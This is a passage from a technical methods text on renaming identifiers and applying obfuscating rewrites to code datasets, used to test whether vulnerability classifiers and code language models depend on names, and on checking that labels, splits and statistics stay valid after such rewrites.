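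Vulnerability corpora raise a related problem because many contain single functions cut out of larger programs. Such a function uses names that it does not define. If the tool picks one of these as a new name, it connects two unrelated things. Cohen found that two programming tools, Eclipse and Visual Assist, accept such a renaming and turn a program with an undefined name into one that compiles. Choosing a name that occurs nowhere in the program avoids both problems. Placeholders make such a name easy to choose, but a list of real words may well include `count` or `data`, which the program may already use.

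Cut-out functions also limit the choice of parser. Cohen's tool uses the parser from CompCert, a C compiler with a formal definition of the language, and cannot handle some syntax errors. *ObscuraCoder* (Paul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had to rename identifiers in about 55 million programs, many of uncertain quality, across seven languages. It used Tree-sitter, a parser that tolerates errors, with hand-written rules for recognising variables, functions and classes. Where one spelling stood for several things, such as a global and a local variable, it gave them all the same placeholder. This is safe if every occurrence of the spelling changes and the new name is not already in use, because two names then match after renaming only if they matched before. But if any occurrence refers to something outside the program, the tool has to leave that spelling unchanged everywhere.

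Reflection, in which a program looks up its own parts by name while running, can defeat even a careful tool. Here is an example in Python:

```python
class Job:
    def run_backup(self):
        print("done")

    def start(self, task):
        getattr(self, "run_" + task)()
```

The call `start("backup")` builds the text "run_backup" and looks for a method with that name. If the tool has renamed the method to `func031`, the program fails. The name graph doesn't show this dependency because the full name appears only in the definition. Shen and colleagues exclude names that could affect this kind of lookup from renaming. A conservative tool will exclude all method names in any class that uses `getattr` on itself, in both vulnerable and safe code.

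### Grades of renaming

Replacement names can range from close equivalents of the originals to names that suggest the wrong answer. The table shows six grades of renaming applied to the C function above.

| Grade | `log_user_bad` | `unsafe_buf` | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonym | `record_user_faulty` | `risky_buffer` | Does the answer depend on the exact word? |
| Anonymous placeholder | `func412` | `var305` | How well does the classifier do without informative names? |
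| Visually ambiguous token | `lI1Il1lI` | `lI1lI1lI` | Can it also keep similar names apart? |
| Term from an unrelated field | `prescribe_dose` | `insulin_level` | Can it ignore real words that have no bearing on the code? |
| Misleading name | `log_user_checked` | `bounded_buf` | Does it follow the name or the code? |
| Name from a donor program | `compute_mean` | `total` | Does its answer move towards the donor? |

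Near-synonyms keep most of the cue's meaning, so a classifier that relies on alarming words could pass a test that uses them. They are more useful as a mild baseline. To build *HEJ-Robust*, a set of buggy Java programs for testing automatic repair, Rabbi and Yang (2026) hid a name, asked two language models to fill the gap, and chose a replacement by its similarity to the original. They renamed only one identifier per program, so every other name remained as a cue. Shen and colleagues also took near-synonyms from a language model, but deliberately did not search for the name that would most mislead the model under test. Such a search measures the worst case, so its result is not comparable with that of an ordinary renaming.

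Anonymous placeholders are the standard choice for removing lexical cues. *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (2023) also used random strings such as `oe4yqk4cit2maq7t`. A language model usually splits such a string into many tokens, which lengthens the program and may push its end past the model's input limit. Short placeholders reduce that risk. The study's most useful idea is to anonymise variables, function definitions and function calls separately, and then all together, which can show which kind of name the model depends on.

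In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) also replaced names with visually ambiguous tokens and with terms from unrelated fields, such as the names of hormones. Both remove the useful information in the names, but they create different difficulties. A model may confuse variables whose names look alike, so a low score with ambiguous tokens is weak evidence that it relied on lexical cues unless it also scores low with ordinary placeholders. Terms from another field look more like the names in normal code. If a model does well with them and badly with placeholders, the strangeness of the placeholders is a more likely cause than the missing information.

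A misleading name can misdescribe what the code does or suggest the wrong label. Le and colleagues give the example of a function named `compute_max` that adds numbers, but that name has no bearing on security. To test a vulnerability classifier, an experimenter needs a conflict set, in which the names suggest one label but the code's correct label is the other. The experimenter should choose the misleading words by counting how often words appear under each label in the training data, because the words that predict a label are specific to a corpus and may not sound alarming to a person.

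New names can be taken from another program, the donor, instead of being chosen by hand. Shen and colleagues assigned the donor's names by kind and order of appearance, so the first variable in the donor supplied the new name for the first variable in the target. Because the names all come from one program, they belong together as they would in real code. Where the programs had class labels, Shen and colleagues picked a donor from a different class, which for a vulnerability classifier means one with the opposite label. They did not check that the donor's names were wrong for the target, so some will fit by accident and weaken the test.

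### What renaming leaves in place

The renamed C function still contains `strcpy`, the type `char`, the number 16 and the original order of statements. Renaming also leaves string contents and layout unchanged unless step 6 deals with them. An automatic formatter can easily standardise layout, but the other features are part of the program. Some are legitimate evidence, as `strcpy` is here, and others may be shortcuts.

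Research on identifying programmers from their code suggests how much information can remain after names are removed. Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code*, collected solutions by 30 programmers to the same eight competition problems. They deleted the comments and standardised the layout, then trained two classifiers on seven of the problems to recognise each solution's author and tested them on the eighth. Since everyone solved the same problems, the classifiers had to rely on habits of style.

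They then rewrote the code with two obfuscators, tools for making code hard to read. Stunnix replaces names, constants and strings but keeps the structure. Tigress can also rewrite the structure completely. The table shows how often each classifier named the right author. Guessing would be right 3.3% of the time.

| Test code | Random forest, trained on original code | Random forest, trained on obfuscated code | Neural network, trained on original code | Neural network, trained on obfuscated code |
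|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | – | 75.4% | – |
| Stunnix | 37.1% | 62.5% | 39.2% | 50.4% |
| Tigress | 3.3% | 24.6% | 3.3% | 12.1% |

Both classifiers fell to the level of guessing on code obfuscated with Tigress, but the code still contained clues to the author, and retraining recovered some of them. A low score from the old classifier therefore doesn't show that a rewrite has removed a shortcut. To test that, an experimenter should train a new classifier on rewritten code.

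The Stunnix figures may overstate how much the structure alone reveals. Horlboge and colleagues produced the new names with MD5, a function that always turns the same input into the same string. They gave the tools random seeds, but if the seeds did not affect the names, a programmer's favourite variable name would have become the same string in every file, and the classifier could have learned that string instead of the name.

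### Moving an external name out of its use sites

Names from libraries are not eligible for renaming, but an experimenter can move them. Shen and colleagues add an assignment that gives the external object a new local name, and then use the local name everywhere else. In the C example, this binding block takes one line:

```c
void func412(const char *var087) {
    char *(*func066)(char *, const char *) = strcpy;
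    char var305[16];
    func066(var305, var087);
    printf("xxxxxx xxxx: %s\n", var305);
}
```

The added line declares `func066` as a pointer to `strcpy`, so `strcpy` no longer appears next to the buffer but is still in the function. A classifier that matches the word anywhere in the function will still find it, while one that relies on what the code does has to trace `func066` back to `strcpy`. This tests whether a model can follow an alias, but does not show how it would behave if the name were absent.

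The binding block also makes the function longer and, in C, adds a kind of declaration that many functions never use. Either could change the score. To control for this, Shen and colleagues inserted a similar block of dead code (code that has no effect) without moving any external name. Comparing the two versions removes part of the insertion's effect but not all of it, because only the version with the binding block requires the model to follow an alias.

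Paul and colleagues replaced the names of imported libraries with placeholders in about a quarter of their programs, accepting that those programs would no longer work. This was reasonable because they were training a model to restore the names. In a test set, the same replacement would remove information that the label may depend on.

### Stronger transformations

Renaming cannot expose a classifier that relies on structure, such as the `static void` pattern in Juliet, so the structure has to be rewritten too. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, catalogued 19 techniques in three classes. Layout techniques change the surface of the code, data-flow techniques change how it stores and reads values, and control-flow techniques change how it moves from one step to the next. The table covers the main families and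 compilation, each of which removes a possible cue but introduces a new regularity.

| Transformation | Example | Cue it removes or weakens | Regularity it introduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering conditions | `a == b` becomes `b == a` | usual order of operands | constants on the left |
| Loop and branch rewriting | `for` becomes `while`; `if` becomes `switch` | frequency of particular keywords | counters declared before the loop |
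| Encoding constants | `16` becomes `19 - 3` | particular numbers and strings | sums that people rarely write |
| Restructuring data | several variables become one array | number and type of variables | unusual indexing |
| Dead code | a branch that never runs | length and word counts | unused variables, repeated filler |
| Control-flow flattening | all steps become cases in one loop | nesting and order of steps | the same loop in every function |
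| Virtualisation | the function becomes data for a small interpreter | nearly all visible structure | the same interpreter in every program |
| Compilation to assembly | source becomes processor instructions | comments, layout, local names, choice of loop | habits of the compiler |

Control-flow flattening shows how such a rewrite can separate a shortcut from the concept. A repaired version of the C function might copy the name only if it fits:

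```c
if (strlen(name) < 16)
    strcpy(buf, name);
```

A classifier could learn that a `strcpy` directly under an `if` is usually safe, without reading the condition. Flattening breaks the code into steps and uses a variable to record which one comes next:

```c
int next = 1;
while (next != 0) {
    switch (next) {
    case 1: next = (strlen(name) < 16) ? 2 : 0; break;
    case 2: strcpy(buf, name); next = 0; break;
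    }
}
```

The check still protects the copy, but the copy is no longer under the `if`. To see that the code is safe, a reader has to notice that step 2 runs only when step 1 allows it. This removes the shortcut but also makes the task harder, so either change could explain a lower score.

Dead code is easier to add but also easier to recognise. Rabbi and Yang insert the same statement, which prints the word "log", at the start of each function they transform this way, and a classifier could learn to ignore it. More varied filler could come from other functions in the corpus, chosen without regard to their labels. Obfuscators hide that a branch never runs by using opaque predicates, which are conditions whose result is fixed but not obvious. For example, `n * (n + 1) % 2 == 0` is true for every unsigned integer `n`, because one of two neighbouring numbers is always even.

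Virtualisation, the most extreme method, translates a function into instructions for an invented machine and adds an interpreter that runs them. The original statements are no longer visible, and most of the classifier's input is the interpreter. Compiling to assembly is less drastic and uses existing tools. It may not remove function names, so Brust and colleagues replaced them separately in their compiled version of Juliet.

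A more extensive rewrite is more likely to change the label by mistake, for instance when a compiler optimises away the flawed code. Li and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to carry out their transformations. This made it practical to cover four programming languages, but it does not guarantee that each program still behaves as before.

No rewriting tool can remove every possible shortcut from every program. Horlboge and colleagues prove this for traces of authorship. A perfect anonymiser would have to turn any two programs with the same behaviour into identical text, since any remaining difference could identify the author. Comparing the anonymised texts would then show whether two programs behave the same, which no algorithm can decide for all programs. The same argument applies to any tool meant to leave only a program's behaviour visible. An experimenter therefore has to choose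 which suspected shortcuts to remove.

### Random placeholders

Placeholders numbered in order of appearance can reveal the label in a corpus built from templates, as `VAR0` and `VAR1` may in the cleaned Juliet code.

Chirkova and Troshin ran into another version of this problem when they trained a model to find bugs made by replacing one variable with another. If they had numbered the variables before inserting the bugs, a correct line such as `VAR1 = VAR2 + VAR3` might have become `VAR1 = VAR3 + VAR3`, and the missing `VAR2` would have revealed the change. They therefore inserted the bugs first and numbered the variables afterwards.

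Their alternative was to draw the numbers at random for each program, so there is no sequence to break. For example, `my_y = np.sin(my_x) + my_x` becomes `VAR38 = np.sin(VAR801) + VAR801`. *Empirical Study of Transformers for Source Code* (2020), by the same researchers, drew from a fixed stock of 1,000 placeholders, independently for each piece of code, so `total_cnt` could be `var341` in one piece and `var110` in another. The stock must have at least as many placeholders as any one program has different names. In their experiments, models trained with random numbers did about as well as models trained with ordered ones, or slightly worse.

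A tool should draw random numbers separately for each program. If it replaces "bad" with the same random code throughout the corpus, a classifier can still use that code as a cue. Fixing the random seed makes the renamed set reproducible, and Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this for their random names in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*. Giving every number three digits, as in `var087`, keeps the placeholders the same length.

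Randomising the numbers leaves the declarations in their original order. If the smaller buffer always comes first, a model can still learn to treat the first buffer as the unsafe one. The tool can also shuffle the declarations where their order has no effect on the program.

### Equal treatment of both classes

Renaming only the suspicious names keeps the rest of the code natural but can preserve the cue. Suppose 60% of vulnerable functions and 5% of safe ones contain an alarming word, and a tool replaces only those words with placeholders. The rule "vulnerable if there is a placeholder" is then right for 60% of the vulnerable functions and 95% of the safe ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 77.5%, the same as the alarming words gave before. A classifier trained on the cleaned code can learn this rule, though one trained on the original code may not have. Renaming every eligible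 name removes this difference between vulnerable and safe functions.

A malware classifier can learn to detect packing instead of harmful behaviour if packing is more common among the malicious programs in its training data. Packing is a transformation that compresses or encrypts a program, which then unpacks itself when it runs. Honest developers use it to protect their code or make downloads smaller, but *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) reports that in real malware datasets a much larger share of malicious programs than harmless ones are packed. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) describes a direct test for reliance on packing, which is to pack harmless and malicious test files with the same tool and scan them again. A classifier that has learned to treat packed files as malicious will then raise false alarms on the harmless ones.

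In a renamed set, vulnerable and safe functions should go through the same tool with the same settings and draw their new names from the same pool. A conflict set uses different words for the two classes by design, so it is suitable for testing but should not be used for training. For a patch pair (a vulnerable function and its repaired version), names that appear in both versions should get the same replacements, so that the repair remains the only difference.

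Some transformations apply only to certain programs, so identical settings can still give different results. From 164 Java programs, Rabbi and Yang obtained 603 variants by reordering conditions but only 7 by reversing the initial value of a Boolean variable. A tool may also fail more often on long or complicated functions, and if those are more often vulnerable, dropping the failures changes the proportion of vulnerable functions in the test. Shen and colleagues completed failed renamings by hand so that every version of their test contained the same 600 programs. If that would take too long, the experimenter can drop each failed program from every version, along with its partner if it belongs to a patch pair, and report how many programs of each class were dropped.

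## Checking that the label is still true

Experimenters usually argue that the labels of a renamed set are still true because the rewrite left each program's behaviour unchanged. But the behaviour may have changed, and even if it didn't, the label may no longer be true. A check on behaviour only tests for the first problem.

### Same behaviour, different label

Readability labels are the clearest case, because names and comments are much of what makes code readable. In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) applied 13 kinds of rewrite to 100 Java and 100 Python classes to see whether automatic readability scores would drop. After they shortened or scrambled the names, the language model GPT-6.1 Sol gave a lower score to 99% of the changed Java versions. Dorn, an older statistical model, did so for only 56%. No people rated the rewritten classes, but it is safe to assume that meaningless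 names make code harder to read. An experimenter who kept the old ratings as labels would wrongly conclude that GPT-6.1 Sol was the less reliable of the two, because its scores dropped more often.

Labels about comments have the same problem. *CCISolver* (2025) looks for comments that misdescribe the code next to them. Deleting the comment leaves nothing to judge, and renaming a parameter in the code but not in the comment can make an accurate comment wrong.

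A hard-coded credential is a password or key written directly into source code. Renaming its variable doesn't change which account it opens, but it may change the label, because the people who label such strings often go by the variable's name. GitHub's *CodeQL library for Java/Kotlin*, part of a code analysis tool, defines a password variable as one whose name indicates that it may hold a password. Biringa and Kul (2025), in *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs*, sort credentials into eight categories, one of which is for credentials that have "Auth" in the variable name and fit no other category. Renaming the variable removes the credential from that category. It can also leave a reader unable to tell that the string is a credential, as when `token_secret: 'cjdmmh3'`, one of their examples, becomes `var305: 'cjdmmh3'`.

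Other credentials have a recognisable format. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) covers JavaScript on live websites, where minification (automatic shortening of the code) has already removed the informative names. It recommends searching for the fixed formats that cloud providers use for their keys. Results on a renamed set for this task should list fixed-format credentials separately from those recognisable only from a name.

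Some security flaws depend on things that a program's output does not show. This function is adapted from an example by D'Silva, Payer and Song, in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*:

```c
void login(void) {
    char pwd[64];
    fgets(pwd, sizeof pwd, stdin);
    check_password(pwd);
    memset(pwd, 0, sizeof pwd);
}
```

The last line overwrites the password so that an attacker who later reads the memory will not find it. Nothing in the program reads `pwd` after that, so a compiler may delete the line as useless. Without the line, the program gives the same results but has a listed flaw, CWE-14. Researchers have soundly proved this optimisation correct, but their proofs cover only what the program computes.

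Inserting filler code can also create a timing flaw without changing a program's results. If a program takes longer for some secret keys than for others, an attacker who times it can learn something about the key. Programmers prevent this with constant-time code, which performs the same steps whatever the secret is. Filler at the start of such a function delays every run equally and does no harm, but filler in only one branch of a condition that depends on the secret makes the running time depend on the secret too.

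Compilation can also make a label false. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, compiled eight cryptographic libraries with many compiler versions and settings and ran 44,604 tests on the resulting binaries. They found operations that depended on secret data even where the source code had none, including in libraries whose source was formally verified. An experimenter who compiles a corpus to remove its names cannot assume that labels about timing still hold.

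D'Silva and colleagues give a definition that covers all these cases. Two programs are equivalent only relative to what an observer can see. For example, one program sets `x = 5` and `y = x + 1`, and another sets `x = 3` and `y = x + 3`. An observer who sees only the final `y` cannot tell them apart, but one who also sees `x` can. Let obs(x) stand for everything a check observes about program x. If the label depends only on that, so that c(x) = g(obs(x)) for some rule g, then

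obs(T(x)) = obs(x) implies c(T(x)) = c(x).

For a readability label, obs must include the names, so no renaming can satisfy the condition. For a timing label, obs must include the running time.

Memory errors raise a further problem because the C standard does not define what a program does after it writes past the end of a buffer. "The same behaviour" therefore has no clear meaning for the runs that make the program vulnerable. Compilers also take advantage of undefined behaviour. For example, a programmer might guard against signed integer overflow with `if (n + 100 < n) exit(1);`. Because signed overflow is undefined, the compiler may assume that it never happens and delete the check. *Silent Bugs Matter*, by Xu, Lu and colleagues, studies security bugs that correct compilers introduce in ways like this.

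### Published rewrites that change behaviour

Rewrites that are meant to preserve a program's behaviour often change it. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, searched the literature and found 28 publications that described a total of 94 rewrites as semantics-preserving. They implemented 39 of these, from four publications that shared their code, and ran them on Devign. They inspected up to 20 results of each by hand and found that 23 of the 39 had changed what the code does.

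In one of the errors, a function had two consecutive loops that both used a counter declared above them. The rewrite moved the declaration into the header of the first loop, so the second loop referred to a variable that was no longer in scope.

A rewrite failed this inspection if even one result was wrong, so the 59% figure is not the share of rewritten programs that are broken. Some of the errors came from applying a tool to new data. For example, functions in Devign can contain assembly code, which one renaming tool was not designed to handle. Still, 25 of the 28 publications rename variables, and none of the 16 rewrites that passed was a renaming.

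The inspection also sets only a loose limit on the errors that remain. A rewrite that damages 5% of programs has a 36% chance of producing 20 good results in a row (0.95 to the power of 20). Even if all 20 results are good, the true error rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Rare errors often depend on some feature of the input. For example, a tool that deletes line breaks works until a program contains a `//` comment, and then the code after the comment becomes part of it.

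Hort and colleagues ran two vulnerability classifiers, VulBERTa and PLBART, on the output of the 16 remaining rewrites, and 49% of the predictions changed. Two unrelated coin flips would differ about as often (50%), even though by the published counts more than half of the rewritten functions differed from the originals only in whitespace or comments. For VulBERTa, a majority vote over the original and rewritten versions of a function was right about 51% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the model's predictions on the original functions alone.

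The classifiers may be that fragile, but a processing mistake, such as matching predictions to the wrong functions, would produce much the same numbers. Sending unchanged functions through the rewriting pipeline would distinguish the two explanations, but Hort and colleagues do not report doing so.

### Checks, from weakest to strongest

The table lists the common checks, roughly in order of how much they show about behaviour. Human review comes last because only it can check the label directly.

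| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The text follows the grammar of the language | Undeclared names, changed behaviour |
| Compiling or type checking | Every name refers to something of a suitable type | Names that now refer to the wrong thing |
| Same syntax tree apart from names | Nothing but names changed | Variable capture, lookup by name at run time |
| Existing tests | Same results on a few chosen inputs | Inputs that nobody thought of |
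| Differential testing | Same results on many generated inputs | Rare inputs, timing, data left in memory |
| Formal proof | Same behaviour on every input | Anything the proof does not count as behaviour |
| Human review | A person judged the label to be true | Subtle errors, programs outside the sample |

Checking that a rewritten program still parses catches very few mistakes. *Bugs in the Shadows* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python class with a method called `__lt__`, which Python runs when a program compares two objects with `<`. The refactoring tool Rope renamed the method to `compare` throughout. The new program parses, but it stops with an error at the first comparison. Oliveira and colleagues caught the mistake without running the program, by comparing a type checker's warnings before and after the change. In 1,152 attempted rewrites of various kinds, this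 method exposed 29 separate bugs in Rope.

Compiling would have caught the misplaced loop counter, unless a global variable had the same name. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) collects 226 reported bugs in the refactoring tools of three Java editors. In 185 cases (82%) the new code did not compile, and in the other 41 it compiled but behaved differently. One tool moved a method into a subclass without adjusting a call inside it, so the call reached a different method and the program printed 20 instead of 10. *Formalizing and Automating Fine-Grained Move Refactorings Across Methods* (2026) cites a lower share, 67.2%, for bugs that show up as compilation errors or crashes. Both figures come from known bugs, and compilation errors are hard to overlook, so silent changes in behavior are probably more common than the figures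 suggest.

Single functions cut out of a larger project usually do not compile, so the experimenter has to either recover the rest of the project or skip every check that runs the code.

Comparing syntax trees is a good check for renaming because it rules out every other kind of edit. The check should also confirm that each name still refers to the same declaration as before. If it only ignored the names, it would accept a change from `limit - used` to `used - used`, since both are one name minus another. Even with this added step, it cannot detect names that a program looks up while running. *From Obfuscated to Obvious* (2025) reports a JavaScript program that chose its methods from a list of strings. A language model changed the program's behaviour when it renamed the variables.

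Structural rewrites change the syntax tree, so the experimenter has to run the code to check that it still behaves the same. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how much ordinary tests miss. They asked six language models to simplify or speed up short Python programs without changing what they do. To check the results, they used differential fuzzing, running the old and new versions on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and counting any difference in output as a failure.

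Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites failed. Of the 933 failures, 202 had passed every test that came with the program. Having more tests did not help, as the tests missed about 22% of the failures both in a dataset with about 21 tests per program and in one with 3. These models are no longer the strongest, but the result about tests does not depend on that. *DIFUZZI* (2026) is a public tool that automates the method and needs no existing tests.

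Matching outputs on ordinary inputs are weak evidence that a rewritten program keeps its vulnerability label, because a vulnerable program and its patched version usually match on those inputs too. A better test includes an input that triggers the flaw, when one is known. For a buffer overflow, the rewritten vulnerable program should still write past the buffer on that input, and the rewritten patched program should still handle it safely. A memory checker, which reports writes outside a buffer, can detect the overflow even when the output looks normal.

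A formal proof covers every input, but only the behaviour included in its model, which can be extended beyond what a program computes. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) uses a definition of behaviour that also records what a program leaks, and proves that a function for comparing two blocks of memory does not leak their contents. A careless version would stop at the first mismatch, and an attacker could use the timing to guess a secret piece by piece.

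Human reviewers can check whether the label is still true, but they are slow and miss errors. Language models could review far more programs. GPT-5.4 recognised 93.8% of the 226 bugs that Gheyi and colleagues collected, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B recognised 80.5%. But all 226 rewrites were faulty, so these figures do not show how often the models would reject a correct one. Using a language model to check the labels for a test of language models also risks circularity, because the checker and the tested models may misread the same programs.

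### Locking the lines that cause the flaw

Another approach is to rewrite only the code around the flaw. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, did this with 100 Juliet programs, 20 for each of five types of flaw. They first removed the usual giveaways from comments, directives, function names and strings. Two of the researchers then marked the lines that cause each flaw, and the team applied 26 kinds of rewrite, such as renaming variables and inserting dead code, only to the other lines.

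Every rewritten program had to compile, and two researchers independently judged whether its meaning was unchanged. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). Five of the 100 programs failed these checks at first, and the team revised them.

Lu and colleagues then asked ten language models whether each program was vulnerable and why. For a vulnerable program, a correct answer counted only if the model also named the right cause. Another language model, GPT-5, judged the causes. With a basic prompt, the average F1 score under this rule fell from 53.5% to 26.8%. When the prompt named the type of flaw to look for, the score fell from 62.0% to 47.5%.

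The rewrites made the programs harder to follow, so a drop in performance does not have to come from reliance on irrelevant features of the code. Lu and colleagues reason that it must, since the flaw did not change.

Locking the lines that cause a flaw does not guarantee that the label stays true. In the C function that copies a name into a 16-character buffer, the `strcpy` line causes the flaw, but the label also depends on the size of the buffer and on whether earlier code checks the length. A rewrite could change either without touching the locked line, so the later review is essential. Locked lines also keep their wording, including any lexical cues. Variable names like `dataBadBuffer` are not among the hints that Lu and colleagues describe removing.

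Their published recall figures suggest that the original set contains 50 vulnerable programs and the rewritten set 52. Recall is the share of vulnerable programs that a model gets right, so it must be a whole number divided by the number of vulnerable programs. Nearly all the figures for the original programs are multiples of 1/50, and nearly all those for the rewritten ones are multiples of 1/52. Either two labels changed or the sets are not exact pairs. Two programs cannot explain a drop of this size, but comparing the number of vulnerable programs before and after rewriting is an easy check.

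### How wrong labels change the score

Suppose a classifier gives the right answer for a share a of the programs, and the rewrite has made a share e of the labels wrong. Suppose also that the wrong labels are independent of the classifier's mistakes. With only two possible labels, an answer counts as correct in two situations:

- The label is right and so is the classifier, which happens in a share a(1 − e) of cases.
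- The label is wrong and so is the classifier, which happens in a share (1 − a)e of cases.

The measured accuracy is the sum:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = a − e(2a − 1).

With a = 0.90 and e = 0.10, this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The score drops eight points even though the classifier is as good as before. An experimenter who did not check the labels could easily attribute the drop to reliance on lexical cues. The drop is larger for better classifiers, ranging from zero for one that guesses to ten points for a perfect one.

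Labels that were already wrong in the original corpus have the opposite effect. If the same share e is wrong in both the original and the renamed set, and independent of the classifier's mistakes in each, then

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap.

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a true ten-point fall in accuracy looks like a six-point fall. Label errors that were there before the rewrite can therefore hide a classifier's dependence on names. If the rewrite itself introduces errors, the classifier can look more dependent on names than it is.

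Independence is a convenient assumption but often a doubtful one, because the long, complicated functions that rewriting tools handle incorrectly may also be the ones that classifiers get wrong. Without the assumption, the measured accuracy can lie anywhere from a − e, if the classifier is right on every mislabelled program, to a + e, if it is wrong on all of them. For a = 0.90 and e = 0.10, the range is 80% to 100%.

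The formula also shows how many programs a reviewer should check. If a reviewer checks 20 programs and finds no wrong labels, the error rate could still be 14%, which would lower a score of 90% by about 11 points. To keep the effect below one point, the error rate has to be under 1.25%. To be 95% confident of that, a reviewer would have to check about 240 randomly chosen programs and find no wrong labels.

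## Splits, comparison conditions and statistics

### Four combinations of training and test data

An experimenter with a checked renamed set can compare a classifier's scores on the original and renamed versions of the same programs. Training a second classifier on a renamed copy of the training data gives four scores instead of two.

| Trained on | Tested on | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | How well does the classifier do when it has the names? |
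| Original | Renamed | How much does the same classifier lose without them? |
| Renamed | Renamed | How well can a classifier learn the task without names? |
| Renamed | Original | Does what it learned carry over to ordinary code? |

The third score helps interpret the second. Suppose a classifier scores 92% on original code and 70% on renamed code. If a new classifier trained on renamed code scores 88% on renamed code, then that code still holds enough information for 88%, and the first classifier was not using it. If the new classifier scores only 71%, either the names carried information that the task needs or this kind of classifier cannot get that information from the rest of the code. Even 88% does not prove that the new classifier learned the concept, because retraining is also a good way to find cues that the renaming left behind.

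Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, ran a similar comparison on a different task, which was to find the file that a bug report is about. Their models ranked 100 candidate files for each of 300 reports. Every model saw the file paths (folder and file names), and some also saw the first 50 lines of code. The researchers replaced the paths with meaningless identifiers for the renamed test, and shuffled the paths in half of the examples for the altered training data. The table shows how often the top-ranked file was right, averaged over three training runs.

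| Paths in training | Model sees code | Original test paths | Meaningless test paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | 53.0% | 1.4% |
| Original | yes | 54.3% | 30.2% |
| Half shuffled | no | 50.0% | 3.1% |
| Half shuffled | yes | 48.6% | 36.8% |

Seeing the code seems to make almost no difference on the original paths, but it makes a difference of about 30 points on the meaningless ones. The models without code also serve as a negative control. On the meaningless paths, they had almost no information to use, and they scored close to the 1% expected from guessing.

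Shuffling paths in training seems to lower the score on the original test by about six points and raise it on the other test by about as much, but both estimates are uncertain. The three runs behind the 36.8% had a standard deviation of 4.9 points, and in a larger model the same training was associated with a higher score on original paths (61.0% against 57.3%). A comparison of training conditions should include several runs of each, with the same number of examples and the same settings.

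Renaming only part of the training data is a separate condition, because the model can still learn from the original names that remain. *VulnScout-C* (2026), which presents a vulnerability detector for C, applied random renaming with a probability of 0.2, so most of the training data kept its original names.

### Keeping copies on the same side

Renaming produces a second copy of every program. If an experimenter mixes the two versions and then splits them at random, `log_user_bad` may end up in the training data and its renamed copy, `func412`, in the test data. A classifier that has memorized the structure of the first can label the second correctly without having learned to detect overflows. Its score on renamed code will be too high, which hides its dependence on names. Splitting the programs before renaming them prevents this, because every version of a program stays on the same side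 of the split.

Copies that were in the corpus from the start are harder to deal with. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, found that 84% of the functions in Juliet had a near-copy with the same label. They trained LineVul, a detector built on CodeBERT, on random splits and measured its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a correlation between predicted and true labels that is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for guessing. Removing the copies that the test data shared with the training data lowered the MCC from 0.909 to 0.814. The drop was almost entirely in recall, which fell from 0.945 to 0.799.

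The effect can be larger. In *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026) studied SecretBench, a collection of possible passwords and keys from public code, each with the 200 characters before and after it. Of its 97,479 snippets, 69% were exact copies of another snippet and a further 9% were near-copies. They trained four classifiers on a subset of 23,352 snippets under three conditions. The table gives the MCC.

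| Classifier | All copies left in | Exact copies removed | Tested only on unique snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT, fully trained | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GraphCodeBERT, only the last layers trained | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| LSTM (an older type of neural network) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Removing the leaked items lowers the LSTM's score from 0.92 to 0.77. The ranking changes little, but the gap between the best and worst classifiers grows from 0.08 to 0.25, so the leaked copies had hidden most of that gap. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because the last column also uses different test items, and a snippet that resembles no other may be harder to classify.

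Their method for finding near-copies would not work on a renamed set. It counts two snippets as near-copies if their names and literals overlap enough. After renaming, two copies of a program share few names and would pass as unrelated. An experimenter should therefore search for copies in a separate version of the corpus, where the names in each program are replaced by placeholders numbered in order of appearance. This makes copies that differ only in their names identical. The numbering can leak labels to a classifier, but no classifier will read this version.

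The same search finds identical functions with opposite labels, which no classifier can both get right. Croft and colleagues report that a quarter of Juliet's functions have an exact copy with the opposite label. Many are helper functions whose safety depends on the caller. Anonymous naming can create more of these conflicts when names are the only difference between two functions. Patch pairs need the same check. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) reports 180,241 pairs in seven vulnerability datasets whose "vulnerable" and "fixed" versions were identical apart from spacing. Most of these pairs came from BigVul.

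### Grouping related programs

Programs that are not copies can still share clues. Functions from one project share naming habits and helper code, and Juliet's test cases for one flaw share a template. Functions repaired in the same commit (a recorded set of changes) may share the same repair. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) found commits that made the same fix in several functions, and random splitting had scattered those functions across training and test data. For their dataset, PrimeVul, they kept functions from the same commit in the same split, trained on the oldest 80% of the functions and tested on the newest 10%.

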